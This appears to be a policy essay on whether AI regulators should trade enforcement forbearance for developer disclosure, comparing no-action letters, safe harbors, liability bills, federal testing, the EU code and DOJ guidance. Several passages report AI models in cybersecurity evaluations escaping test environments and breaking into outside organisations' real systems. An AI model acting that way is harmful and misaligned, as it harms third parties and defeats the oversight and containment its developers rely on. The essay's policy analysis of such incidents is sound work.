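# Should AI regulators trade enforcement forbearance for disclosure from developers?

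## What a regulator gives and what a developer discloses

Enforcement forbearance is a regulator's decision not to enforce a rule against someone, or to enforce it more lightly, while the rule stays in effect. American agencies that oversee securities, energy and consumer lending have all practised it, often in exchange for information they would struggle to obtain on their own. Since 2025, US lawmakers and agencies have begun to offer AI developers this kind of exchange.

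A case from July 2026 shows why a developer might want such a trade. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which a model had reached the open internet and broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The two organisations it had managed to contact had noticed nothing, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, but it published its findings a week after the review began.

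That same day Representative Lori Trahan called for hearings and legislation, writing that "We can't run AI safety on the honor system," CFO Dive reported. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discussed whether a developer could be criminally liable under the main US anti-hacking statute for what an autonomous model does. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, sent Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI demands for documents about safety incidents. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, and agencies use such demands to gather evidence ahead of possible litigation, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC had opened its inquiry over the summer and would not comment further on it, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI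 over safety incidents* (2026), so it is unclear how much Anthropic's own disclosure had to do with the demands. Other developers may become less willing to disclose anyway. A commentary in VCU News, *How the Anthropic hacking incident is exposing the fragility of AI governance*, predicted that voluntary candour would last only as long as it did firms little harm, and that a lawsuit over one firm's disclosure would discourage others from disclosing.

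A regulator that promises forbearance is trying to make it less risky for companies to be candid. It can make this promise because it has enforcement discretion, the freedom to choose which violations of the law it pursues. Agencies rarely have the staff to pursue every violation, so they use this discretion constantly, mostly without announcing it. In a bargain for disclosure, the agency tells a particular company in advance what it will let pass and on what conditions. A company that receives this relief (the usual synonym for forbearance) may still be breaking the law, but one enforcer has assured it that it won't act on the violation.

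### How a no-action request works

The best-documented kind of relief is the no-action letter, a written reply in which an agency or its staff says it will not pursue enforcement if the company asking does exactly what it described. The model is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. A government task force praised the SEC's practice in 1955, and by the time of the agency's *Procedures Utilized by the Division of Corporation Finance for Rendering Informal Advice* (1980), a single division was sending more than a thousand such letters a year. Other agencies copied the practice, including the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which opened its own process with *Informal Staff Advice on Regulatory Requirements; Interpretive Order Regarding No-Action Letter Process* (2005).

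A company makes a request when it does not know whether something it plans to do would break a rule. The instructions in the SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* require the company to cite the exact subsection of the statute, name everyone involved, give all the facts needed to reach a conclusion, and explain its own opinion. Staff will not answer questions about unnamed companies or hypothetical situations. The company may ask for confidential treatment in a separate letter.

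The staff's reply usually takes a standard form. In December 2025 the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a central institution for the custody and settlement of US securities, asked for relief to run a pilot that would let its members have their holdings recorded on blockchains. DTC argued that the relevant rules, written for centralised systems, were practically impossible to apply to a voluntary, time-limited experiment. In return, it offered to limit the pilot to large-company shares, US Treasury securities and funds that track major indices, and to let tokens move only between wallets it had registered. In SEC (2025) the staff restated this plan at length and then, "without necessarily concurring with your conclusions and analysis", wrote that they would not recommend enforcement action under the provisions DTC had named. The request and reply are both dated December 11, which suggests that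 the two sides had settled the terms before DTC sent its final version.

The letter gives DTC narrow protection. The staff based their position on the facts in DTC's request and warned that different facts might call for a different response. They took no view on any other federal or state law. The letter lapses three years after the pilot's launch, and the staff reserved the right to modify or revoke it sooner. The commissioners can also still decide to bring a case, because under the SEC regulation that FindLaw reproduces, staff opinions are not an official expression of the Commission's views. A company may, however, rely on a senior official's statement as the view of that official's division. According to the SEC's *No Action Letters*, staff sometimes let other companies with substantially similar facts rely on a letter as well, so a letter to one company can start to work like a general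 rule.

Companies are not entitled to an answer. The 1980 release lists several reasons for declining a request, the first being that staff may be unable to verify the facts behind it. This limits what an agency can learn from the procedure, since staff work from the company's own description. If a company leaves out something important, the letter it receives does not cover what it is really doing, but this safeguard works only if somebody later discovers the omission.

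Staff can also give relief in return for almost no information, or stop giving relief. Companies often ask the SEC whether they may leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot for their annual meeting. For the 2025–26 season, the staff stopped assessing nearly all of these requests, but offered not to object if a company stated, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) ended that offer in August, and the division now answers none of these requests so that staff can spend the time on other filings.

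### Relief that looks similar and is not

People who argue about AI bargains often use "safe harbor", "sandbox", "waiver" and "immunity" interchangeably. Their legal effects differ a good deal, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask whom each one binds.

| Form | What it does | Who must respect it | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-action letter | States that staff will not pursue a described plan | The staff who signed it, until they withdraw it | The commissioners, other agencies, states, private parties |
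| Safe harbor | Protects anyone who meets conditions written into a law or rule | The agency, and normally the courts | Anyone with a claim under a different law |
| Regulatory sandbox | Relaxes some rules or penalties during a supervised trial | The agency that runs it, for the rules it named | Other agencies, other states and usually private parties |
| Waiver | Lifts a requirement for a company or a class of companies | The agency, and normally the courts | Anyone relying on a requirement still in force |
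| Advisory opinion | Explains how the agency or its staff read the law | Often only the office that gave it | Courts, which can read the law differently, and private parties |
| Immunity from private suits | Takes away a right to sue | The people and companies who would have sued | Regulators and prosecutors, unless the statute covers them too |
| Federal preemption | Displaces state law | States, and often people suing under state law | Federal agencies, and people suing under federal law |

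A safe harbor removes the need to ask the regulator for forbearance. In 1972 the SEC adopted Rule 144, which set the conditions under which holders of certain unregistered shares could resell them. Its staff then stopped giving opinions on that exemption for shares acquired after the rule took effect. A seller who meets the conditions can sell without asking the agency, so the agency learns nothing from that seller unless it has made reporting one of the conditions.

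A waiver makes an act lawful, while a no-action letter records an enforcer's agreement to overlook it. In April 2026 SEC staff issued an order, described in Mayer Brown's *Division of Corporation Finance Issues Exemptive Order for Certain Tender Offers*, that released some public offers to buy a company's shares from the requirement to stay open for at least 20 business days. A buyer who meets the order's conditions can close sooner without breaking the rule. The form for the SEC's *Requests for No-Action, Interpretive, Exemptive, and Waiver Letters* requires the applicant to choose one of these categories. In an interpretive letter, the SEC's nearest equivalent to an advisory opinion, staff explain what a statute or rule means for a real set of facts, rather than how they will respond.

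DTC's pilot resembles a sandbox because it is temporary, small and closely watched. But a sandbox is usually a standing programme that takes applications from many companies. Utah runs one for AI and signs a contract, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, with each company it admits.

The term "immunity" causes the most confusion. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave a no-action letter in 2017 and again in 2020 to Upstart, a lender that uses an AI model to decide who gets credit and at what price. The Bureau later described the letter as "immunizing" Upstart from fair lending charges over its algorithm, meaning charges the Bureau itself might have brought. Borrowers who believed the model had discriminated against them were not parties to the letter and had not given up any claims of their own.

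Preemption, by contrast, limits state law. On the day the FTC sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about the safety of its chatbot. An FTC no-action letter would not have stopped the suit, but a federal statute displacing the state laws it relied on might have. Some of the AI bills in Congress would displace state law to varying degrees.

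### Three kinds of disclosure

The developer's side of the bargain needs to be defined as carefully as the regulator's, because "disclosure" can mean describing a plan, admitting a failure or handing over data during a trial.

A company that describes a plan before acting has done nothing wrong yet and wants certainty about how the regulator will treat the plan. It has some reason to be thorough, since the relief covers only the facts it states. The main risk is drawing the regulator's attention. According to Axios' *SEC issues rare "no-action" letter for crypto token* (2025), the SEC invited cryptocurrency firms to come in and talk for years, and the firms complained that accepting only brought enforcement actions. The agency, for its part, learns only what the company intends, and a developer cannot describe in advance a behaviour that it does not expect its model to show.

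In a self-report, a company tells an authority about a violation or failure it has found. Anthropic's post resembled one, though it was addressed to the public. A self-report is more valuable than a plan because something has actually gone wrong, but it is also far riskier to disclose. It may serve as an admission, and a prosecutor or a victim can read it as easily as the agency that offered leniency. So the company has to weigh the punishment it expects after reporting against the chance that nobody would ever have found out. It also decides how much to disclose. Anthropic described three incidents from one set of tests, but Casar (2026), a member of Congress writing to its chief executive, complained above all that the company had not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container.

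California, New York and Illinois each require developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents". In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered another company's systems. LawAI, a research institute that favours mandatory reporting, thought it far from clear that the three states' laws covered this breach.

Disclosure of trial data is more routine. In return for its no-action letter, DTC agreed to send SEC staff thirteen items every quarter, including trading volumes, outages, and the name of any blockchain it had refused to approve, with the reason. The staff learn how the system behaves in use, which they could not have learned from a plan, but only for as long as the company thinks the relief is worth keeping. Upstart, for example, had agreed to notify the CFPB before making significant changes to its model. In April 2022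 it gave notice that it planned to add a large number of new variables, and the Bureau wanted time to examine them. Upstart instead asked the Bureau to end the letter, which freed it to change the model without review. Its bank partners had made 1.3 million loans the year before, and the Bureau no longer had advance notice of changes to the model.

One agreement can combine all three kinds of disclosure. DTC described its plan, promised quarterly figures, and agreed to notify staff of any serious disruption or intrusion as soon as reasonably practicable. But evidence about one kind of disclosure may not apply to another. The thousand letters a year that the SEC's staff once wrote show that companies will explain their plans to get certainty, and this is weak evidence that a developer would report a break-in by its own model in exchange for a lighter penalty. A self-reporting programme may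 work where firms expect an inspector to find the violation anyway, but fail where no one is inspecting. Filing quarterly figures on time is little evidence that a firm would disclose a failure the reporting form didn't cover.

Some people think regulators should trade forbearance for disclosure, some think they should refuse to, and others think legislators should require the disclosure and give nothing for it. They disagree on four points of fact: whether relief leads companies to disclose information they would otherwise withhold, whether regulators learn anything from it that they can use, whether letters written for one company become rules for everyone, and how much an agency's promise is worth to a developer when others can still sue.

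## Bargains offered to AI developers since 2025

Most of the bargains that companies, legislators and federal officials have proposed or set up for AI developers since 2025 are closer to a safe harbor, open to any developer that meets the terms, than to the letter that SEC staff wrote to DTC. Some give developers relief by taking away other people's right to sue. The offers are easiest to compare by what the developer must disclose, what relief it gets in return, and who grants it.

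### OpenAI's two proposals

OpenAI made the earliest offer in March 2025, while the White House was collecting comments on its planned AI Action Plan. The company's vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed a partnership between AI companies and the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for testing advanced models. Companies would keep the government informed about their systems' risks and capabilities, in part by letting officials test models on secure federal premises. In return they would get "liability protections", including exemption from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane also wanted participants to receive classified threat intelligence, an easier path to government contracts and strong protection for any information they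 shared.

He described this as extending a tradition in which the government gives the private sector relief in exchange for "learnings and access", in this case relief from the 781 AI-related bills he counted in state legislatures that year. But he acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state law would take an act of Congress. The department that received the information could not grant the main part of the relief, so a company that opened its models to testers early would have been trusting Congress to grant it later.

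Lehane left the developer's side of the bargain vague. He did not list the documents a company would hand over or say whether it would have to report failures. The newsletter Transformer, in *What AI companies want from Trump*, called the tone "utterly shameless" and interpreted the emphasis on voluntary cooperation to mean that OpenAI wanted no mandatory testing or safety standards. Other developers answered the same request differently. Anthropic argued that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence of them. Like OpenAI, Google wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, and it asked the government to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements".

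By August 2025 OpenAI was asking for less. In a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that the state treat frontier developers as compliant once they had signed a parallel framework. Either the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency would count. OpenAI would have qualified almost at once, because it had announced a week earlier that it would sign the code and had also committed to evaluations by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had replaced the Safety Institute.

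Under this plan, companies would give information to the EU or the US federal government, and California would grant the relief. Lehane argued that national bodies can run tests that "a state simply cannot do", because the tests need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is a reasonable argument for national testing of, say, whether a model helps with biological weapons, but a weaker one for California to stop checking. A signature shows that a company has made a promise to another authority, and California would have had to rely on that authority to find out whether the company kept it.

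### Immunity in return for published documents

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act, S. 2081), which set out both sides of a bargain in detail. Before releasing a product, a developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, and keep both current. The model card describes the sources of the training data, the test methods and results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape how the product behaves, including the system prompt, which users normally don't see, any "constitution" that guided the training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers. The developer could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would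 also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failure modes.

In return, the developer would be immune from civil claims over errors the product made while a "learned professional" was using it to serve a client. The term covers people with a licence and a duty of care, such as doctors and lawyers. The bill defines "error" to include false or incomplete output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, so the immunity would cover ordinary carelessness. It would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. People could still sue under state law for fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or over use outside professional work, and a patient whose doctor relied on a bad answer could still sue the doctor.

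The developer would have 30 days to update its documents after deploying a new version or discovering a new and material failure mode. If it missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for harm that happened after the deadline and that the missing update caused. An injured patient would, in effect, have to show that the doctor would have acted differently had the developer published the flaw. A developer that found a dangerous flaw could stay silent for 29 days and keep its protection, unless a court considered the silence reckless.

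No regulator would receive or check these disclosures. The model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", but the first official to assess this would probably be a judge hearing a client's claim. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025), Lummis denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity", pointing to the disclosure it requires and to the professionals who remain responsible for their advice. She is right that the protection has conditions and is limited to one kind of use, but it is blanket in the sense that every developer that publishes would qualify without any official deciding whether the disclosure was worth the protection.

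In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which would shield developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". It would apply to anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million in computing costs. Critical harms start at death or serious injury to 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

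To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It would also have to publish a safety and security protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its risk assessments at release. The protocol need only be a high-level summary, and the developer could redact "proprietary information" as well as trade secrets without the written justification that the RISE Act requires. The developer would not need new documents for a model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

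The bill's protection begins at its thresholds, so a developer that had published its documents could face an ordinary negligence suit if its model seriously injured 99 people, but not if it seriously injured 100. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 would almost certainly have fallen below the thresholds, so the bill would have given neither company any reason to report them.

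A developer with a similar protocol of its own could also be "deemed to have complied" in other ways. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code, or it could sign an agreement that gave a federal agency access to its models and help evaluating them, and let the government release information about evaluations of models already on the market. It would then certify the agreement to the state's attorney general. A separate clause accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, so a developer that had published one there might have gained immunity in Illinois without disclosing anything new.

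The first two routes closely match what OpenAI had asked of Newsom, but in Illinois a federal agreement would have given the developer immunity, whereas in California it would have satisfied a duty. The clause was also loosely drafted, because it deems a developer to have complied with the whole subsection, including the condition about recklessness. A court would probably have read it as waiving only the publishing duties, but a defendant could have argued that it waived the recklessness condition too.

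OpenAI backed the bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints part of a *Wired* report that described this as an apparent change of strategy, since the company had until then mostly opposed bills that would make developers liable. OpenAI said the approach reduces serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill, and its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require public safety and child protection plans, set up an incident reporting system, and make developers liable when their models seriously harm children.

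Two law professors whom Munis interviewed thought the bargain required too little of developers. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called publication "a very weak requirement" for near-total protection in extreme events. Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to the recklessness standard, saying that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the state of mind of whoever caused the harm and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. The Secure AI project, an advocacy group, reported that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As the group described it, the question did not mention the reports that developers would have to publish, so the result is weak evidence of how people would judge the trade.

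Munis's experts expected the bill to fail. The Senate had sent it to a panel on AI and social media. The last entry in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), dated March 27, records that a committee deadline was moved to April 24, and the record lists no vote. Illinois now has a different law on frontier developers, which, like laws in some other states, requires them to report critical safety incidents.

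### Federal testing without legal relief

The federal government has obtained much of the access that OpenAI offered in 2025 without granting what OpenAI asked for in return. In May 2026 CAISI, a center within the standards agency NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier agreements that it had renegotiated. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The center therefore learns more about these models than any published model card discloses. NIST said developers get information-sharing and help improving their products in return,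 and did not mention legal protection.

In June an executive order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). But Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, listed as an open question whether the testing would be "truly voluntary after all".

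The White House finalised the detailed framework in August. The administration invited staff from leading AI companies to hear an overview, but three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that it did not plan to publish the text. Masnick (2026), in *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad They Won't Show You What's In*, a hostile commentary, quoted both reports and complained that developers outside the meeting could not learn the details. The text was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, called the framework a "de facto" licensing system. He did not know which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

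A developer that declines testing breaks no law, but it cannot know how the White House would respond, and a company planning a release may not want to take that risk. If developers took part freely, they were willing to give deep access without any promise of forbearance, which weakens the case for offering it. If they took part because they feared refusing, the arrangement is closer to a disclosure mandate that no legislature passed and whose terms the public cannot read.

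It has also become less clear who receives the information. Officials at the testing center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A developer may be much less comfortable showing a weakness to a president's staff than to government scientists.

The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The last two words come from an executive order that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" as far as the law permits. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) explains that the Justice Department ties the new term to the existing statutory definition of AI. In federal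 documents, the term therefore covers ordinary business software as well as frontier models and does not mean a machine more capable than people.

On the same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have a board-level committee review internal reports on how well the controls worked. Reports to a company's own board do not inform a regulator, and the administration announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'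 safety commitments*).

The signatories and their critics disagree about the accord's significance. Basu reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation that left other questions open. Duball reported that Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

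The accord does not promise forbearance. The FTC demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, both signatories, within weeks of Trump listing the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He had left the FTC off that list, which might have suggested that it would hold back. Companies may have gained time, since the accord refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations" and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

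### Credit from prosecutors

The Justice Department may yet give the accord some legal weight. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "SI". Attorney General Todd Blanche's nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations, so it does not require companies to disclose anything. But prosecutors may credit a programme that gave AI risks appropriate attention even if it failed to prevent misconduct. Detecting a problem in time to fix and report it "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively" (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

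A company hoping for this credit would need to have information ready. According to Smalley, prosecutors may ask which tools it uses to track risks, what it has authorised its AI to do, and how managers learn of incidents. Robinson added that they will examine whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people and its systems did. They may also question a company's choice to use a service that stores no prompts or outputs. In his memo, Blanche calls the White House accord informative, and Robinson listed its role in compliance reviews as something to watch. If a company signed the accord and then ignored it, prosecutors could judge its programme against its own promises.

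In March 2026 the Department of Justice issued its first department-wide policy on corporate crime. According to the law firm AGG's summary, firms that report their own misconduct, cooperate fully and repair the failure may escape prosecution or get a much smaller penalty. The policy trades forbearance for self-reporting, and prosecutors decide company by company. Unlike with a no-action letter, the company has to report before it learns what relief it will get.

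The trade may also be worth less to AI developers than it seems. Under the December memo, unexpected behaviour by a system does not by itself create criminal liability. The ordinary rules apply, and liability usually depends on whether responsible people knowingly took part or were wilfully blind. A developer whose model unexpectedly breaks out of a test may therefore have little criminal exposure, and so little to gain from the trade. Firms whose staff knew have the most to gain, but also the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

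### Europe's code of practice

In Europe disclosure is already compulsory, and signing a voluntary code changes how the regulator treats a company. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and Article 56 provides for the code that both OpenAI's letter and the Illinois bill proposed to use. Signatories document their models. Those with the most powerful models also send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission, and report serious incidents to it. Transformer noted that the third draft of the code, written before any company signed, reduced the amount of information companies would have to share.

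In return, a signatory can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act. The Commission said in 2025 that for signatories it would concentrate on checking whether they kept to the code, and that companies that had not signed could expect more requests for information. It also promised that for a year, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would not accuse it of breaking the law. From that date the Act lets the Commission fine providers, and requires it to take commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

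The Commission therefore extended forbearance to everyone who signed. The relief was modest, lasted a year in its strongest form, and left the legal duties in place. Of all these offers, it is the clearest case of a regulator giving something in exchange for regular information about frontier models.

### Case-by-case forbearance and blanket immunity

Only the Justice Department's policy has an official weigh one company's conduct and decide how lightly to treat it. Utah's regulatory mitigation agreements are even closer to a no-action letter because the company knows the terms in advance. The RISE Act and SB 3444 offer blanket immunity, and OpenAI's March proposal would have worked much the same way for any company that joined. Federal testing and the accord offer no legal relief.

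| Offer | What the developer discloses | Relief | Who gives it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Model access and risk information, unspecified | Liability protection, exemption from state rules | Congress | Blanket immunity for participants |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Whatever the EU code or a federal agreement requires | Counts as compliance with California's rules | California | Substitute for state compliance |
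| RISE Act | Public model card and specification | No civil suits over errors in professional use | Congress | Blanket immunity, one type of use |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Public safety protocol and report, or an equivalent | No liability for critical harms | Illinois legislature | Blanket immunity, largest harms |
| Federal testing | Models, often before release | None stated | No one | Access without relief |
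| White House accord | Internal reports to the board, outside audits | None stated | No one | Self-regulation |
| Justice Department | Self-reports and records | Credit for compliance, possibly no charges | Federal prosecutors | Case-by-case forbearance |
| EU code | Reports to the AI Office | A year's patience, lighter scrutiny, possibly smaller fines | European Commission | Forbearance for all signatories |

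## The case for trading relief for disclosure

Supporters of these bargains point out that companies usually learn about their products' dangers earlier and in more detail than officials do, through their own tests and complaints from customers and workers. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) offers a theory of how regulators get information despite this gap. It argues that to write a sensible rule, an agency has to know how large a risk is, what causes it, what would reduce it and what else the remedy might do. A car-safety agency that knew only how many lives airbags save overall could require a design that inflates hard enough to injure children.

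An agency may be unable to find this information for itself. In the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to show that tobacco companies were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Its laboratory staff tested tobacco, paper and filters almost around the clock and found nothing useful. Investigators learned much more from industry informants and from patent applications in which the companies had boasted of their methods for controlling nicotine. Nobody on the FDA's team had ever been inside a cigarette factory until the head of Philip Morris agreed to show them one.

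The gap is probably at least as wide in AI. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins in its own records, before the victims it contacted had noticed anything. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI has often caught regulators off guard, citing early drafts of the EU's AI Act that failed to address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The paper proposed that developers tell governments about upcoming training runs, safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and incidents, including near misses. Kolt did this work at Google DeepMind, which would have been one of the companies reporting.

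### Why companies keep quiet

A company that expects to be punished for what it discloses has a reason to disclose nothing. Its competitors usually want it to stay quiet too, since what it tells a regulator about a hazard can lead to rules for all of them.

Coglianese and colleagues used a game between two companies, with made-up payoffs, to show how a regulator might break this silence. If both companies keep quiet, each gets 10. If company B talks while company A keeps quiet, B gets 9 and A gets nothing, so B has no reason to talk as long as it trusts A to stay silent. If the regulator rewards B enough to raise its payoff for talking alone to 11, B is better off talking whatever A does. A can predict this, so it talks too, because that gets it 4 instead of nothing, and the regulator hears from both companies after rewarding only one.

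Differences between companies' interests help regulators get information. In the 1970s makers of aerosol sprays tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), propellants that damage the ozone layer. The S.C. Johnson Wax Company had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used CFCs in few of its products. It announced that it would stop using CFCs, and officials learned that a ban was feasible. Frontier developers are not united either. OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides on the Illinois immunity bill.

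An agency can order companies to disclose information only where Congress has given it the authority, and it has to know what to ask for. Companies tend to answer only what they are asked, and officials struggle to prove that an answer left something out. Under the US law on toxic substances, companies that withheld studies risked fines of up to $25,000 a day, yet they handed over 11,000 undisclosed studies once the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered an amnesty. Some said the rules had been unclear. Coglianese and colleagues concluded that a regulator with enough time should look for a willing source before issuing orders, because orders create a hostile relationship that is hard to repair.

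The EPA has offered relief in exchange for data as well as for old studies. It reportedly offered amnesty to large animal farms that installed air monitors, covering any violations the monitoring uncovered. Under a programme called Project XL, it waived some permit requirements at an Intel semiconductor plant in Arizona in return for an alternative plan to cut pollution. Companies in the programme had to supply extensive information about their plans and accept continuing monitoring, much as DTC did for its blockchain pilot.

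Coglianese and colleagues were less hopeful about information that a company supplies to get permission for something, since the company has a strong incentive to submit whatever helps its case. When Eli Lilly applied to sell the drug Oraflex, it did not disclose deaths among patients overseas. The drug reportedly caused about 50 deaths in the United States before the company withdrew it. A developer that asks for a no-action letter has a similar incentive. The argument for the trade is therefore stronger when regulators grant relief for reporting bad news than when they grant it for a well-presented plan.

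Coglianese and colleagues also defended some secrecy. A company that shares information with an agency may face retaliation from others in its industry, so it will say more if they can't tell that it talked. They suggested that agencies might keep some conversations confidential for three to five years and then release the records. They conceded that rewarding a company for what it says off the record can look exactly like corruption.

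### Leniency with a threat behind it

Relief is worth having only if the regulator could plausibly do something worse. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), an influential account of how leniency and punishment fit together, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pictured enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator first tries persuasion, which takes few resources. If persuasion fails, it moves up to tougher sanctions, with the harshest at the top. Valerie Braithwaite, in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007), added that the regulator should move back down once the other side cooperates. John Braithwaite wrote in *Responsive regulation*, a summary on his website, that the regulator's visible capacity to escalate is what motivates cooperation lower down the pyramid.

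Forbearance in return for disclosure belongs near the base of the enforcement pyramid. On this theory, it should work as long as developers expect the regulator to escalate to tougher measures if they hide something. The White House accord has a base, but the administration has not described any tougher measures above it.

However, *Rewards and Regulation* (Braithwaite, 2002) argues that punishment is more useful than reward in regulation, partly because companies are likely to game a regulator's rewards. A lighter penalty for a company that admits a violation is fairly easy to reconcile with this view, but immunity for a company that publishes a few documents looks much more like the kind of reward Braithwaite distrusted.

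Braithwaite also argued that money will capture and corrupt regulation that is only a transaction between the state and business, and he wanted third parties involved. A confidential deal between an agency and a developer is such a transaction, so his safeguard conflicts with the secrecy that Coglianese and colleagues thought necessary to get companies to share information. They proposed audits by inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside US agencies. These audits would let someone outside the deal examine it without revealing it to the developer's competitors. But an inspector general is still part of the government and would be a poor stand-in for the people a model might harm.

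### Safe harbors for reporting and auditing AI

Researchers have proposed versions of the trade for AI that are more cautious than the bills in Congress and Illinois. Kolt and colleagues noted that developers may avoid reporting because they could lose trade secrets, damage their reputations, face legal liability, or take all these risks while their competitors stayed quiet. They added that a legal duty to disclose test results may lead some developers to test less rigorously. That would be worse than withholding the results, since nobody, including the developer, would know about the danger.

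One proposal for a voluntary scheme is to share safety reports only with companies that contribute their own. Developers might also put down a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. Neither incentive requires a regulator to forgo enforcement.

They proposed legal relief only in their plan for compulsory reporting, as a safe harbor that would protect companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". It was modelled on existing safe harbors in environmental and financial regulation. They also recommended money for agencies to analyse the reports, and legal sanctions for companies that misreported deliberately or negligently. Independent auditors could help to catch such misreporting.

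This protection looks narrower than the immunity in the RISE Act or SB 3444, because it seems to cover liability that comes from reporting, not liability for harm the model causes. But the two are hard to separate. If a developer reports that its model broke into another company's systems, the report is evidence about the break-in, and a safe harbor that keeps it out of court may decide the case. Kolt and colleagues did not say where they would draw the line.

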